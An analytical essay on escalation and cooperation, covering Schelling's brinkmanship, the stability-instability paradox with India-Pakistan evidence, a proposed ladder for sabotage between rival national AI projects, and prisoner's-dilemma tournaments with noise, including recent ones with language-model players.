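### Risk instead of damage

Schelling saw escalation more as a risk that both sides share than as a climb up a ladder. A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because that would be suicidal, but it can credibly take steps that make an accidental war more likely. The side less willing to bear that risk backs down. Schelling calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

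Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that a strategist should threaten no more than necessary, because a threat may fail or the threatened disaster may happen by accident. Without these errors, there would seem to be no reason to limit a threat's size, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. A strategist can make a threat smaller by threatening a chance of disaster instead of certain disaster.

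Suppose that B loses 2 points and A gains 2 if B backs down, and that each loses 20 in a disaster. B has a one-in-four chance of being unable to back down. If A threatens certain disaster, it expects to lose 0.25 × 20, or 5, and gain only 0.75 × 2, or 1.5. If A instead threatens a disaster with probability q, B backs down if it can when 20q is more than 2, and A benefits when 5q is less than 1.5. Both conditions hold when q is between 10 and 30 percent.

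Suppose that A fails to notice B backing down with probability m and carries out the threat anyway. Backing down then protects B less, so the smallest effective risk rises to 0.1/(1 − m). A also risks disaster even when B has backed down, so the largest risk worth taking falls to 0.3/(1 + 3m). The two limits meet at 15 percent when m is one-third. If A misreads B more often than that, no level of risk makes the threat worthwhile.

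The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into games in which states take turns deciding whether to back down or raise the risk. The danger can grow without either state damaging the other. If five successive steps carry risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, the chance of disaster by the end is about 14 percent.

An exchange can therefore become dangerous even if the replies do not grow. If each attack of size 1 carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, two states with response ratios of 1 have about an even chance of disaster after 34 replies. If their ratios are 0.8 and the risk shrinks with each reply, the total risk is only about 8 percent.

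In the standard brinkmanship models, military strength hardly matters. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) adds a trade-off in which using more force improves a state's chances in the fighting but raises the risk of nuclear disaster. Challengers then use less force when the defender is likely to be more determined. The model also reproduces the stability–instability paradox. When extra force raises the risk of disaster more sharply, highly violent conflict becomes less likely but lower-level conflict becomes more likely.

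Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, reaches a less reassuring conclusion by assuming that risk depends on how long the fighting lasts. A war turns nuclear at a rate n and ends conventionally at a rate s/(p(1 − p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and s scales how quickly wars end conventionally. The probability that a war turns nuclear is n divided by the sum of the two rates. If n and s are both 0.1, the probability is 20 percent for an even match and about 8 percent if one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. States may therefore use more force to end a war quickly. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively.

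Small replies may prolong an exchange, which is an argument against always keeping replies small. But the states in Schram's model make no further choices once fighting begins, so a heavy blow cannot provoke a heavier one. If rivals can keep hitting back, a large reply could make the conflict longer and more damaging.

### When rivals rank acts differently

The most serious objection to the ladder is that two rivals may not have the same one. In 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target in Bosnia because they suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in the conflict as a major escalation.

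If two sides rank attacks differently, their replies can escalate as if the response ratio were above 1, even if both want to repay exactly what they suffered. Suppose A and B score two kinds of attack as follows.

| Act | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing an AI model | 2 | 3 |
| Disrupting a datacenter | 3 | 2 |

Each side prefers the kind of attack that it considers milder. A steals a model, which A scores as 2 and B scores as 3. B repays this with disruption that B scores as 3 and A scores as 4.5. A then repays that with thefts that A scores as 4.5 and B scores as 6.75. Each reply seems to its victim 1.5 times as severe as its sender intended, so the exchange grows as if both sides had a response ratio of 1.5.

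If both sides use only theft, the disagreement no longer matters, because each theft exactly matches the one before. Replying in kind is therefore safer than looking for an equivalent in another domain. Kahn recognised the danger of changing domains. Rung 13 of his escalation ladder, "large compound escalation", covers retaliation in a different theatre from the main conflict, which may be especially provocative if that theatre is sensitive.

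States also skip rungs. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) only after Russia's invasion had taken the conflict to rung 12. The Review argues that the ladder still holds up because Kahn expected each conflict to depart from it and told analysts to adapt it. That is a fair defence of the ladder as a checklist, but if any departure from it is acceptable, the ladder becomes hard to disprove as a theory of escalation.

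Kahn devoted a chapter to the defects of the ladder metaphor. He also compared escalation to a lift in a department store with seven floors, each offering a choice of options. Rivals would then need to agree only on where one floor ends and the next begins, not on the order of all 44 rungs. They could agree most easily on boundaries marked by acts that both sides can see, such as the use of a nuclear weapon.

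### The ladder proposed for AI rivalry

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a much shorter ladder for attacks on rival AI projects. The last column of the table lists what the target would probably notice.

| Level | Threshold below it | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | None | Often nothing |
| Covert sabotage, including the theft of models | Covert sabotage | A theft, or a failure that could be an ordinary fault |
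| Overt cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply | Overt sabotage | An attack, but not necessarily who was behind it |
| Physical attacks on the same targets | Kinetic | Physical destruction |
| Large-scale attacks on datacenters, or threats to assets unrelated to AI | Broader hostilities | A wider conflict |

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to clarify these levels in advance so that neither misreads an act of sabotage and escalates needlessly. But they also see an advantage in attacks that leave few signs and cause little diplomatic fallout. These aims conflict at the covert sabotage threshold. A threshold can restrain two rivals only if both can tell when either has crossed it, and the victim of a covert attack may miss a real crossing or mistake a chip fault for one.

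The hypothetical case also shows how one side could misjudge the levels. A believed it was answering covert sabotage with covert sabotage, because it attacked B's cooling system in secret and caused about the same delay. But Hendrycks and colleagues class attacks on cooling systems as overt cyberattacks. If B used their ladder, it would think A had crossed a higher threshold, although A had tried to match what it thought B had done.

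States are also likely to disagree about stolen models. The thief may regard the theft as ordinary spying, while the victim may think it has lost its lead for good. A state whose rival has no large AI project can't reply in kind, so it might skip levels and turn to targets unrelated to AI, which belong at the top of the ladder.

The kinetic threshold is more promising because physical destruction is hard to overlook, though an explosion could still be an accident or the work of a third state. Below that threshold, rivals would need inspections or shared records to agree on what had happened. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world of mutual sabotage threats. They think such a world would be stable only if states could see much of each other's AI projects, and they leave open whether sabotage would lead to further escalation.

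The proposed ladder ranks attacks on AI projects but has no rungs for the victim's reply or a return to peace. Kahn warned that de-escalation is harder than escalation, because one aggressive side can start a quarrel but ending it usually takes both. Rivals would therefore need to agree in advance which replies are acceptable and how to signal that they have stopped.

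## Whether stability at the top invites conflict lower down

Rivals hold back on the lower rungs of an escalation ladder partly because they fear reaching the higher ones. If they become confident that a conflict will never reach the top, they may start smaller ones more readily. This is the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, quote Snyder's claim that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance".

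### The paradox and the opposing view

The argument has four steps.

1. Two nuclear powers can each destroy the other, so neither can gain from a nuclear war.
2. Neither will therefore start one over anything less than its own survival, and a threat to do so is not credible.
3. A conventional war between them is therefore unlikely to turn nuclear.
4. A state that would gain from a conventional war has less reason not to start one.

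Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, traces the stability-instability paradox to Europe in the 1950s. NATO had weaker conventional forces than the Soviet Union, and the United States was unlikely to invite its own destruction to protect France or Germany. To make nuclear war more likely if the Soviets attacked, the United States stationed troops and tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, so that any invasion would automatically involve American forces. Kapur therefore doesn't count the absence of a Soviet invasion as evidence against the paradox, since American policy was designed to counteract it.

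Critics reject the third step because even a small conflict might grow. Jervis ultimately took this position in 1984, arguing that an attacker could not be sure events would stay under control. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) quotes John Mearsheimer's view that nuclear weapons make states "more cautious about using military force of any kind against each other".

Scholars often blur two views of the stability-instability paradox. Kapur found that some who blamed the paradox for violence in South Asia argued that India and Pakistan feared nuclear escalation, while others argued that the two countries did not.

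### When each view holds

Powell's model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, in which using more force raises the risk of nuclear war, helps reconcile these views. A simplified example (not Powell's own) shows how.

Suppose a strong and a weak state both have nuclear weapons, and one of them holds territory the other wants. The territory is worth 4 points to each. An attacker loses 1 point by starting a fight, and each side loses a further 100 if the fight turns nuclear. The strong state wins 90 percent of full-scale wars but only 40 percent of limited clashes. A full-scale war turns nuclear with probability r, and a limited clash does so with probability r/10. The defender always fights, but can choose whether to turn a limited clash into a full-scale war.

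If the weak state attacks, the strong state expects 3.6 − 100r from a full-scale war and 1.6 − 10r from a limited clash, so it widens the war only if r is below about 2.2 percent. The weak state would lose by provoking a full-scale war, but it expects 1.4 − 10r from a clash that stays limited. If the strong state attacks, it expects 2.6 − 100r from a full-scale war and 0.6 − 10r from a limited clash.

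| Chance that a full-scale war turns nuclear | If the strong state wants the territory | If the weak state wants the territory |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Full-scale attack | Peace |
| 4% | Limited attack | Limited attack |
| 10% | Peace | Limited attack |
| 20% | Peace | Peace |

When the risk rises from 1 to 4 percent, full-scale war disappears and limited attacks become more common, which is the pattern Powell found. Snyder's paradox therefore holds here for large conventional wars but not for small ones. With greater stability, the strong state invades again, but the weak state stops raiding because the strong state can now safely respond with full force. At 20 percent, even a limited clash is too dangerous to start, as Jervis argued.

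Determination matters as well as strength. If the territory is worth 6 to the weak state and only 2 to the strong one, the weak state attacks whenever r is between about 1 and 26 percent, compared with between 2 and 14 percent before. Bailo and Goldsmith infer from Powell's model that nuclear weapons should increase conventional conflict mainly between states that are unequal in both strength and determination.

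Schram's model supports part of Snyder's argument, since a higher nuclear risk makes war less likely. But when neither side cares much about what is at stake, extra risk can leave the defender unwilling to fight, so the challenger takes what it wants unopposed. Besides Hungary in 1956, Schram cites India's conduct in Kashmir in 2019 as an example of using more force to end a dangerous conflict quickly.

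### Statistical tests

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested the paradox using yearly data on pairs of states throughout the international system and found support for it. Two nuclear powers were less likely to fight a war but took more risks in lesser disputes. When only one state had nuclear weapons, both disputes and wars were more likely.

Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts behind the finding on war.

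| | Pair-years | Wars | Rate per pair-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear | 805 | 0 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,814 | 62 | 0.014% |

At the rate for other pairs, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.11 wars, so even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be about a 90 percent chance of no wars. Nuclear powers are more often serious rivals than a typical pair of states, so the true expected number is probably higher, but the table can't show by how much.

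The zero in this table is a problem for standard regression methods because a larger estimated effect always fits the data slightly better. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, contrast their results with earlier work implying that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. A common correction, Firth's method, in the simplest case adds half an observation to each cell. Beiser-McGrath shows that this reverses the finding. The war rate becomes 0.5/806 for nuclear pairs and 62.5/454,815 for the others. War then appears about 4.5 times as likely between nuclear powers (or six times, with Beiser-McGrath's rounded rates), although the data contain no such war.

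Bell and Miller account for earlier conflicts between each pair of states, since states with a history of fighting may be more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They find that pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller think this is because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons, not because the weapons shield them from stronger opponents.

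Whether a single conflict counts as a war can also change the result. One war in 805 pair-years would give nuclear pairs about nine times the war rate of other pairs. The obvious candidate is the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil. Kapur puts the battle deaths above 1,000, the usual threshold for a war, but the University of Alabama's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* gives a figure that could be as low as 352.

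Bailo and Goldsmith object that these studies compare nuclear rivals with pairs such as Botswana and Costa Rica, which would have little reason to fight with or without nuclear weapons. The nuclear group also includes allies such as Britain and France, and 25 of its 44 pairs had no conflict. India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the group's total conflict on Bailo and Goldsmith's scale.

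They instead used a method called synthetic control. For each pair of nuclear rivals, they combined other pairs into an artificial pair with a similar history of conflict up to the point when both rivals had nuclear weapons. They then compared the real and artificial pairs after that point. The artificial India–Pakistan, for example, is 57 percent Egypt–Israel and 32 percent Greece–Turkey, with small contributions from two Latin American pairs.

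| Rivals | Year from which both count as nuclear | Conflict afterwards, compared with the artificial pair |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Clearly higher |
| China and India | 1988 | About the same, and close to zero |
| North Korea and the United States | 2006 | Lower, but with only four years of data |

Only one of the three cases, India–Pakistan, fits the general paradox. The North Korean case also counts against the narrower version that Bailo and Goldsmith drew from Powell, because North Korea is weaker than the United States but has more at stake. The India–Pakistan result is hard to interpret because an insurgency broke out in Indian Kashmir in the late 1980s, and Kapur attributes that insurgency to decades of Indian misrule. A comparison built mostly from Middle Eastern and Mediterranean rivals can't show how much fighting it would have caused if Pakistan had not had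 nuclear weapons.

Snyder's claim was about how stable the nuclear balance is, not whether both states have nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, measured stability more directly with a new dataset of nuclear capabilities. Several of their measures were associated with a substantial increase in the probability of conventional conflict. This is the best statistical support for the paradox, though it rests on a small number of nuclear rivalries.

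Other evidence favours the opposing view. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Together, the tests don't establish that nuclear weapons generally make small conflicts more common.

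### India and Pakistan

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. They occupied a strip of Indian-held territory 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front near Kargil. India drove them back but kept its forces on its side of the line.

Kapur argues that Snyder's paradox cannot explain this. Pakistan wanted to change the border but was the weaker side. After six weeks of a wider war, India could have fielded about 28 divisions against Pakistan's 21. If nuclear war had been almost impossible, India could have responded with full force, so Pakistan would have had more reason to stay at peace. In his account, Pakistan could attack because a full-scale war might turn nuclear, and because that danger would draw in foreign mediators. This is the weak state's position in the middle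 rows of the earlier example.

The disagreement matters for policy because reducing the risk of nuclear war could lead to more attacks in Kashmir if Snyder's paradox explains the violence, but to fewer if Kapur is right.

The evidence is too weak to settle why India held back in the Kargil war. V.P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said the government wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly rejects this explanation, citing public anger and an approaching election, and concludes that Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the main reason. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint* argues that Kargil was not a case of nuclear deterrence, and War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes the claim that nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder. India's restraint may also have been close to ending, since *The Kargil Conflict*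 reports that Indian troops were within days of opening another front across the Line of Control.

Both countries have since tried to change the risks in their own favour. India's "Cold Start" doctrine envisages quick, limited incursions into Pakistan after a terrorist attack. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Power of Bad Ideas* explains that the doctrine assumes Pakistan would not respond to one with nuclear weapons. Pakistani strategists present the short-range Nasr missile as their counter to Cold Start. Pakistan is thus making nuclear war more likely in order to deter a stronger army, as the United States did in Europe.

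In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. In May, India went further than it had at Kargil by striking targets inside Pakistan, and the two sides exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* treats the conflicts of 2025 as a more aggressive form of the paradox, in which stability at the nuclear level encourages limited but high-stakes wars. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent a full-scale war since 1998, despite repeated crises.

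The 2025 fighting is consistent with both views. India may have struck because it thought nuclear war unlikely, and both sides may have stopped because they were no longer sure of that. The fighting also shows how misattribution can become more dangerous when a government believes it can strike without starting a major war, because that government needs less proof of who attacked it before it retaliates.

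### Cyber operations

Lindsay and Gartzke's *Coercion through Cyberspace* extends the stability-instability paradox to cyber operations. The paradox implies that the threat of military retaliation deters cyberattacks that would kill people or shut down a country's power supply. States can then spy, steal and disrupt more freely, as long as they stay well below that level of harm.

Cyber conflict roughly fits this pattern, with many intrusions and few highly destructive attacks, but a simpler explanation is that small intrusions take few resources and large attacks may not achieve much. Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberattacks alone cannot conquer territory and can seldom coerce an opponent, so states will mostly use them to support other kinds of force. If so, destructive cyberattacks could be rare even without a threat of retaliation. Sabotage of AI projects may be different,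 because even a short delay could be valuable to a rival trying to catch up.

### What counts as the top in an AI rivalry

The worst outcome of an AI rivalry could be a war over AI or one state's successful bid for dominance. The stability-instability paradox has different implications in each case.

If the worst outcome is war, the paradox applies fairly directly. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to risk a nuclear war over a stolen model or a ruined training run. Each can therefore expect to get away with some theft and minor sabotage. Kapur's argument is also relevant, because a state that is behind in AI resembles the weak state in the earlier example. It wants to change the situation and may attack the leader's datacenters in the hope that fear of war will limit the response. A moderate risk of war could then encourage sabotage.

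If the worst outcome is a successful bid for dominance, sabotage becomes the punishment that is supposed to deter such a bid, as it is under MAIM. If deterrence worked, there would be fewer bids and so fewer reasons for large-scale sabotage. But states would have to stay ready to carry out the threat, which could mean breaking into rivals' systems long before any bid began. The target might not be able to tell these preparations from an attack.

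Stealing an advanced AI model is also harder to treat as a minor offence. Pakistan's advance at Kargil brought it no closer to being able to win a nuclear war, but a stolen model could bring the thief much closer to dominance. The stability-instability paradox depends on states being able to fight over small stakes without affecting the strategic balance, which is not true of the theft of advanced AI.

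Progress towards dominance is also gradual and partly secret, so there may be no firm threshold below which conflict is safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider AI powerful enough to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to take control over others. A state that believes a rival is about to gain this advantage has an incentive to start a preventive war, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it. A state that doesn't know how its rival judges the race cannot tell which theft might trigger such a war. By Jervis's reasoning, it should be cautious about small attacks too.

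This uncertainty restrains states more when they think the breakthrough is close. While it seems years away, minor sabotage will look safe and may become routine. The same acts could become much more dangerous as the breakthrough approaches, and the two sides may not notice the change at the same time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would allow complete domination. If leaders share that doubt, they have less reason for preventive war, and low-level sabotage again looks safer.

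The paradox also suggests a drawback to the agreed escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. If the threshold is clear, each side knows how much sabotage it can get away with.

More frequent sabotage creates more chances for error even if each act is less dangerous. Suppose states carry out 10 acts of sabotage a year, each with a 2 percent chance of being mistaken for the start of a major attack. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If greater stability halves the risk per act but triples the number of acts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

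Frequent sabotage also makes ordinary faults more likely to provoke retaliation. Suppose that faults ruin 5 of a state's training runs each year in ways that look like sabotage. If its rival sabotages one other run, only one in six suspicious failures is an attack, and a government that wants to be at least 50 percent sure of an attack before retaliating will not retaliate. If the rival sabotages 10 other runs, two-thirds of the failures are attacks, and the government will retaliate after all 15 failures, including the 5 caused by faults.

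## Computer tournaments and evolutionary simulations

Computer tournaments and evolutionary simulations test whether a strategy does well against many others, while algebra can show how it fares against one known strategy. A government needs a strategy that does well against many because it doesn't know which one its rival follows.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries. His book *The Evolution of Cooperation* reports that the second drew 62 entries from six countries, and a program that moved at random brought the field to 63. Every program played every other one, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both tournaments.

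Axelrod thought tit-for-tat won because it never defects first, punishes defection at once, forgives as soon as its partner cooperates, isn't designed to outscore its partner and is easy to understand. Without errors, it can never outscore its partner in a match. It won by achieving cooperation with many different partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. The field suited tit-for-tat because entrants knew the result of the first tournament and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. The average program cooperated 75 percent of the time. When Knight and colleagues added 209 later strategies, tit-for-tat dropped out of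 the top 16, and programs tuned by machine learning took most of the top places.

### Reruns with errors

*Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) collects several early results from tournaments with noise. Tit-for-tat still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misperception. It came sixth of 21 in a rerun of the second tournament with a 10 percent chance of misperception, and 33rd of 165 in a new competition in 2005 with 10 percent noise.

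In the reruns by Knight and colleagues, 1 percent noise lowered the average rate of cooperation from 75 to 65 percent. With this noise, Borufsen's program came tenth among the original entries, ahead of tit-for-tat. It mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it can also break out of alternating and mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks whether its partner is too hostile or random to be worth cooperating with. These extra features were seldom needed in the original tournament, which had no noise.

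Bendor, Kramer and Stout ran a tournament with noise in 1991. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly, and the programs that did well were generous. They cooperated more than their partners did, which let feuds die out.

In Knight and colleagues' results, the best original program under 1 percent noise cooperated slightly less than average (61 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for tit-for-tat). This does not necessarily conflict with the point above, because a program's overall rate of cooperation is a poor measure of its generosity. A program can forgive cooperative partners readily and still have a low rate because it gives up on hostile ones.

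Au and Nau tried to separate accidents from deliberate attacks. Their program learns its partner's habits, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. If the partner breaks a firm habit, the program ignores the break at first and updates its model of the partner only if the break recurs several times. Seven of the program's nine versions finished in the top ten of the 2005 tournament. The best came third, behind two programs that relied on helper programs entered by the same designers. The method requires a partner with regular habits and enough rounds to learn them. In the hypothetical case, state A had little record of restraint by B against which to judge the failed training run.

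### Wu and Axelrod's test of the remedies

Wu and Axelrod compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov directly in a paper reprinted in Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. They used the 63 programs from the second tournament, with matches averaging 151 moves, and gave each intended move a 1 percent chance of turning into its opposite. Each new strategy played all 63 programs, and they averaged its scores over 20 repetitions.

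Wu and Axelrod then put the four new strategies and the 63 old programs into one population in equal shares. In each generation, a strategy's share grew or shrank according to its score against the current population.

| Strategy | Score against the 63 original programs | Share of the population over 2,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 10% of defections) | Higher than all 63 | Grew early, then faded |
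| Contrite tit-for-tat | Higher than all but 5 | Led by generation 1,000 and reached 97% |
| Pavlov with 10% forgiveness | Lower than 48 | Below one in a million by generation 100 |
| Pavlov | Lower than 55 | Below one in a million by generation 100 |

The ranking changed because contrition corrects only a player's own errors. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player defects by accident against a contrite one, the contrite player retaliates and the feud continues. Generosity can end a feud whichever side started it, so it did better against programs not designed for noise. As those programs died out, contrite players increasingly met others who corrected their own mistakes, so random forgiveness was no longer necessary.

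The 97 percent figure exaggerates contrition's advantage. With 1 percent errors, two contrite players average about 2.98 points per round, and two players who forgive a tenth of defections average about 2.91. Small differences compound over generations, so a strategy that scores half a percent more than another grows more than 20,000-fold relative to it in 2,000 generations.

The noise level mattered less. Wu and Axelrod varied it from 0.1 to 10 percent, and both generous and contrite tit-for-tat did well throughout. The generous version did slightly better at low levels and the contrite one did slightly better above 1 percent. However, all the errors were implementation errors, so the result is little evidence about misattribution, under which contrite tit-for-tat does badly.

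### How generosity spreads and breaks down

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations began with a mixed population of strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. The philosopher Patrick Grim notes that with random errors, generous tit-for-tat eventually won instead of tit-for-tat. The next table helps explain why by showing the average score per round of each strategy on the left against each one along the top, assuming a 1 percent error rate and the standard payoffs. In these calculations, generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections.

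| | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.36 | 4.94 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.69 | 2.92 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 0.04 | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

Generous players would need to make up about 36 percent of a population of constant defectors before they outscored the defectors. Tit-for-tat players need less than 1 percent, because they lose almost nothing to defectors and gain a great deal from each other. But once tit-for-tat has taken over, its players earn only 2.25 from one another, while a generous newcomer earns 2.92, so the more forgiving strategy can then spread.

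A generous population then drifts towards leniency, as Nowak found in his 2026 simulations. As unconditional cooperators spread, defectors can return, because a defector earns 4.94 against each unconditional cooperator. *The Pavlov Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports similarly complex cycles among the 16 possible strategies that remember only the previous round.

Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 simulations let strategies respond to both players' last moves, which made Pavlov possible. Pavlov stops the drift because it exploits unconditional cooperators. After an accident by either side, it keeps defecting against them until another accident occurs. In a population of Pavlov players, an unconditional cooperator therefore averages about 1.5 points per round, while the Pavlov players average about 2.95 with each other.

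Whether Pavlov can also resist defectors depends on the payoffs. Imhof and colleagues simulated finite populations in which players made errors and used one of four strategies: always defect, always cooperate, tit-for-tat or Pavlov. Pavlov prevailed if the benefit of cooperation was above a critical value, and always defect prevailed if it was below. Tit-for-tat never prevailed, but its presence lowered the critical value.

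A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Two Pavlov players earn b − c each per round, and a constant defector earns b/2 against Pavlov, so an established Pavlov population resists defectors if b is more than 2c. Spreading among defectors is harder, because in a population split evenly between the two, Pavlov does better only if b is more than 3c. If tit-for-tat displaces the defectors first, Pavlov only has to replace tit-for-tat and then resist defectors, and it can do both if b is more than 2c.

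Pavlov's failure in Wu and Axelrod's simulation is consistent with this, since with the standard payoffs constant defection against Pavlov yields as much as mutual cooperation. Wu and Axelrod also introduced no new strategies after the start, so Pavlov's ability to keep out unconditional cooperators was less useful.

### Language models as players

Researchers have recently added large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to these contests. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments in which models chose each move against classic strategies. They did not flip any moves, but a program that moved at random added some disturbance. When they reintroduced this program after every phase, generous tit-for-tat grew from 2 to 4 of the 24 players, while tit-for-tat stayed at 2.

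The models behaved very differently from one another when matches were short. In matches with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 96 percent of the time and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each set of conditions only once, so small differences between strategies could be due to chance.

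In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Without noise, two cooperative strategies by the same model averaged about 3 points per round under the simplest prompt. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, the average fell to 2.62 for GPT-4o and 2.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that noise level, two players who tried to cooperate in every round would average 2.89 and two tit-for-tat players 2.25, so Claude's cooperative strategies handled errors even worse than tit-for-tat does.

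In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Each simulation had 12 players. At each step, a copy of one player replaced a player picked at random, and more successful players were more likely to be copied. This continued until only one attitude remained. The table averages the results over the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

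| Aggressive players at the start | Aggressive outcome expected by chance | Without noise | With 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% | 65% |

In the evenly balanced populations, noise made an aggressive outcome more common for all 12 combinations, but the averages with noise are close to what chance would produce. Noise mostly removed the advantage of cooperative strategies and gave aggressive ones little advantage.

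### How far the rankings apply to states

Rankings depend heavily on which strategies compete, as the change of leader in Wu and Axelrod's simulation shows. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, reanalysed data from Axelrod's first tournament and found that tit-for-tat's success also depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. The more robust result is that strict tit-for-tat falls in the rankings as errors become common, usually behind strategies that can end a cycle of retaliation.

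Most of these tournaments reverse moves in both directions at the same rate, so an accidental act of cooperation can end a feud that an accidental defection began. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied asymmetric noise and found that errors in the two directions had very different effects. The earlier formula for the long-run rate of cooperation, q/(1 − p + q), illustrates an extreme case. If 1 percent of cooperative moves look like defections but no defection looks like cooperation, p is 0.99 and q is 0 for tit-for-tat, and cooperation eventually disappears. A player who forgives a third of perceived defections still cooperates about 98 percent of the time. One-way errors of this kind are therefore much worse for strict retaliators than the usual tournament noise.

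States also have few opponents. A tournament program can make up for a disastrous match with dozens of good ones, but a government may have only one serious rival. Suppose it is choosing between tit-for-tat and a version that forgives a third of defections, and its rival is either a constant attacker or a tit-for-tat player. In the payoff table for 1 percent errors, the forgiving version scores 0.33 points per round less than tit-for-tat against the attacker and 0.67 more against the tit-for-tat player, so it is the better choice unless the government is more than about 67 percent sure that its rival is a constant attacker.

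That calculation assumes a long rivalry. Over ten rounds with an error rate of 1 percent, the chance that either side makes a mistake is only about 18 percent. There may be no feud to end, while a constant attacker benefits from forgiveness almost immediately. A short rivalry therefore favours stricter retaliation, unless errors are much more common than in most of these tournaments, as may well be the case when attacks are covert.

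## Laboratory experiments with people

People in laboratory experiments have to judge for themselves whether a hostile move was an accident, whereas a tournament program follows a forgiveness rule set by its designer. Experimenters can vary how much participants know when they make this judgment.

### Slow to anger

Fudenberg and colleagues had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. Each game continued after every round with a probability of 7/8, so it lasted about eight rounds on average. A player who cooperated paid a cost, c, to give the partner a benefit, b. In the main treatments, the ratio of b to c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4, and a computer reversed one intended move in eight. Two control treatments used a ratio of 4 with error rates of 1/16 and 0.

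At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 1.5, errors make retaliation too weak to deter defection. Defecting on purpose raises the chance of an actual defection from 1/8 to 7/8, so it saves the player 0.75c on average. Against tit-for-tat, the player then loses 7/8 × 0.75 × 0.75b, or about 0.49b, because the game may end before the partner can retaliate and the computer may reverse either move. Defection is therefore worthwhile if b/c is below about 1.52. Without errors, the limit would be about 1.14. Constant defection is the only equilibrium at a ratio of 1.5. Each of the higher ratios also allows a cooperative equilibrium, in which players start by cooperating and neither can gain by switching to another strategy.

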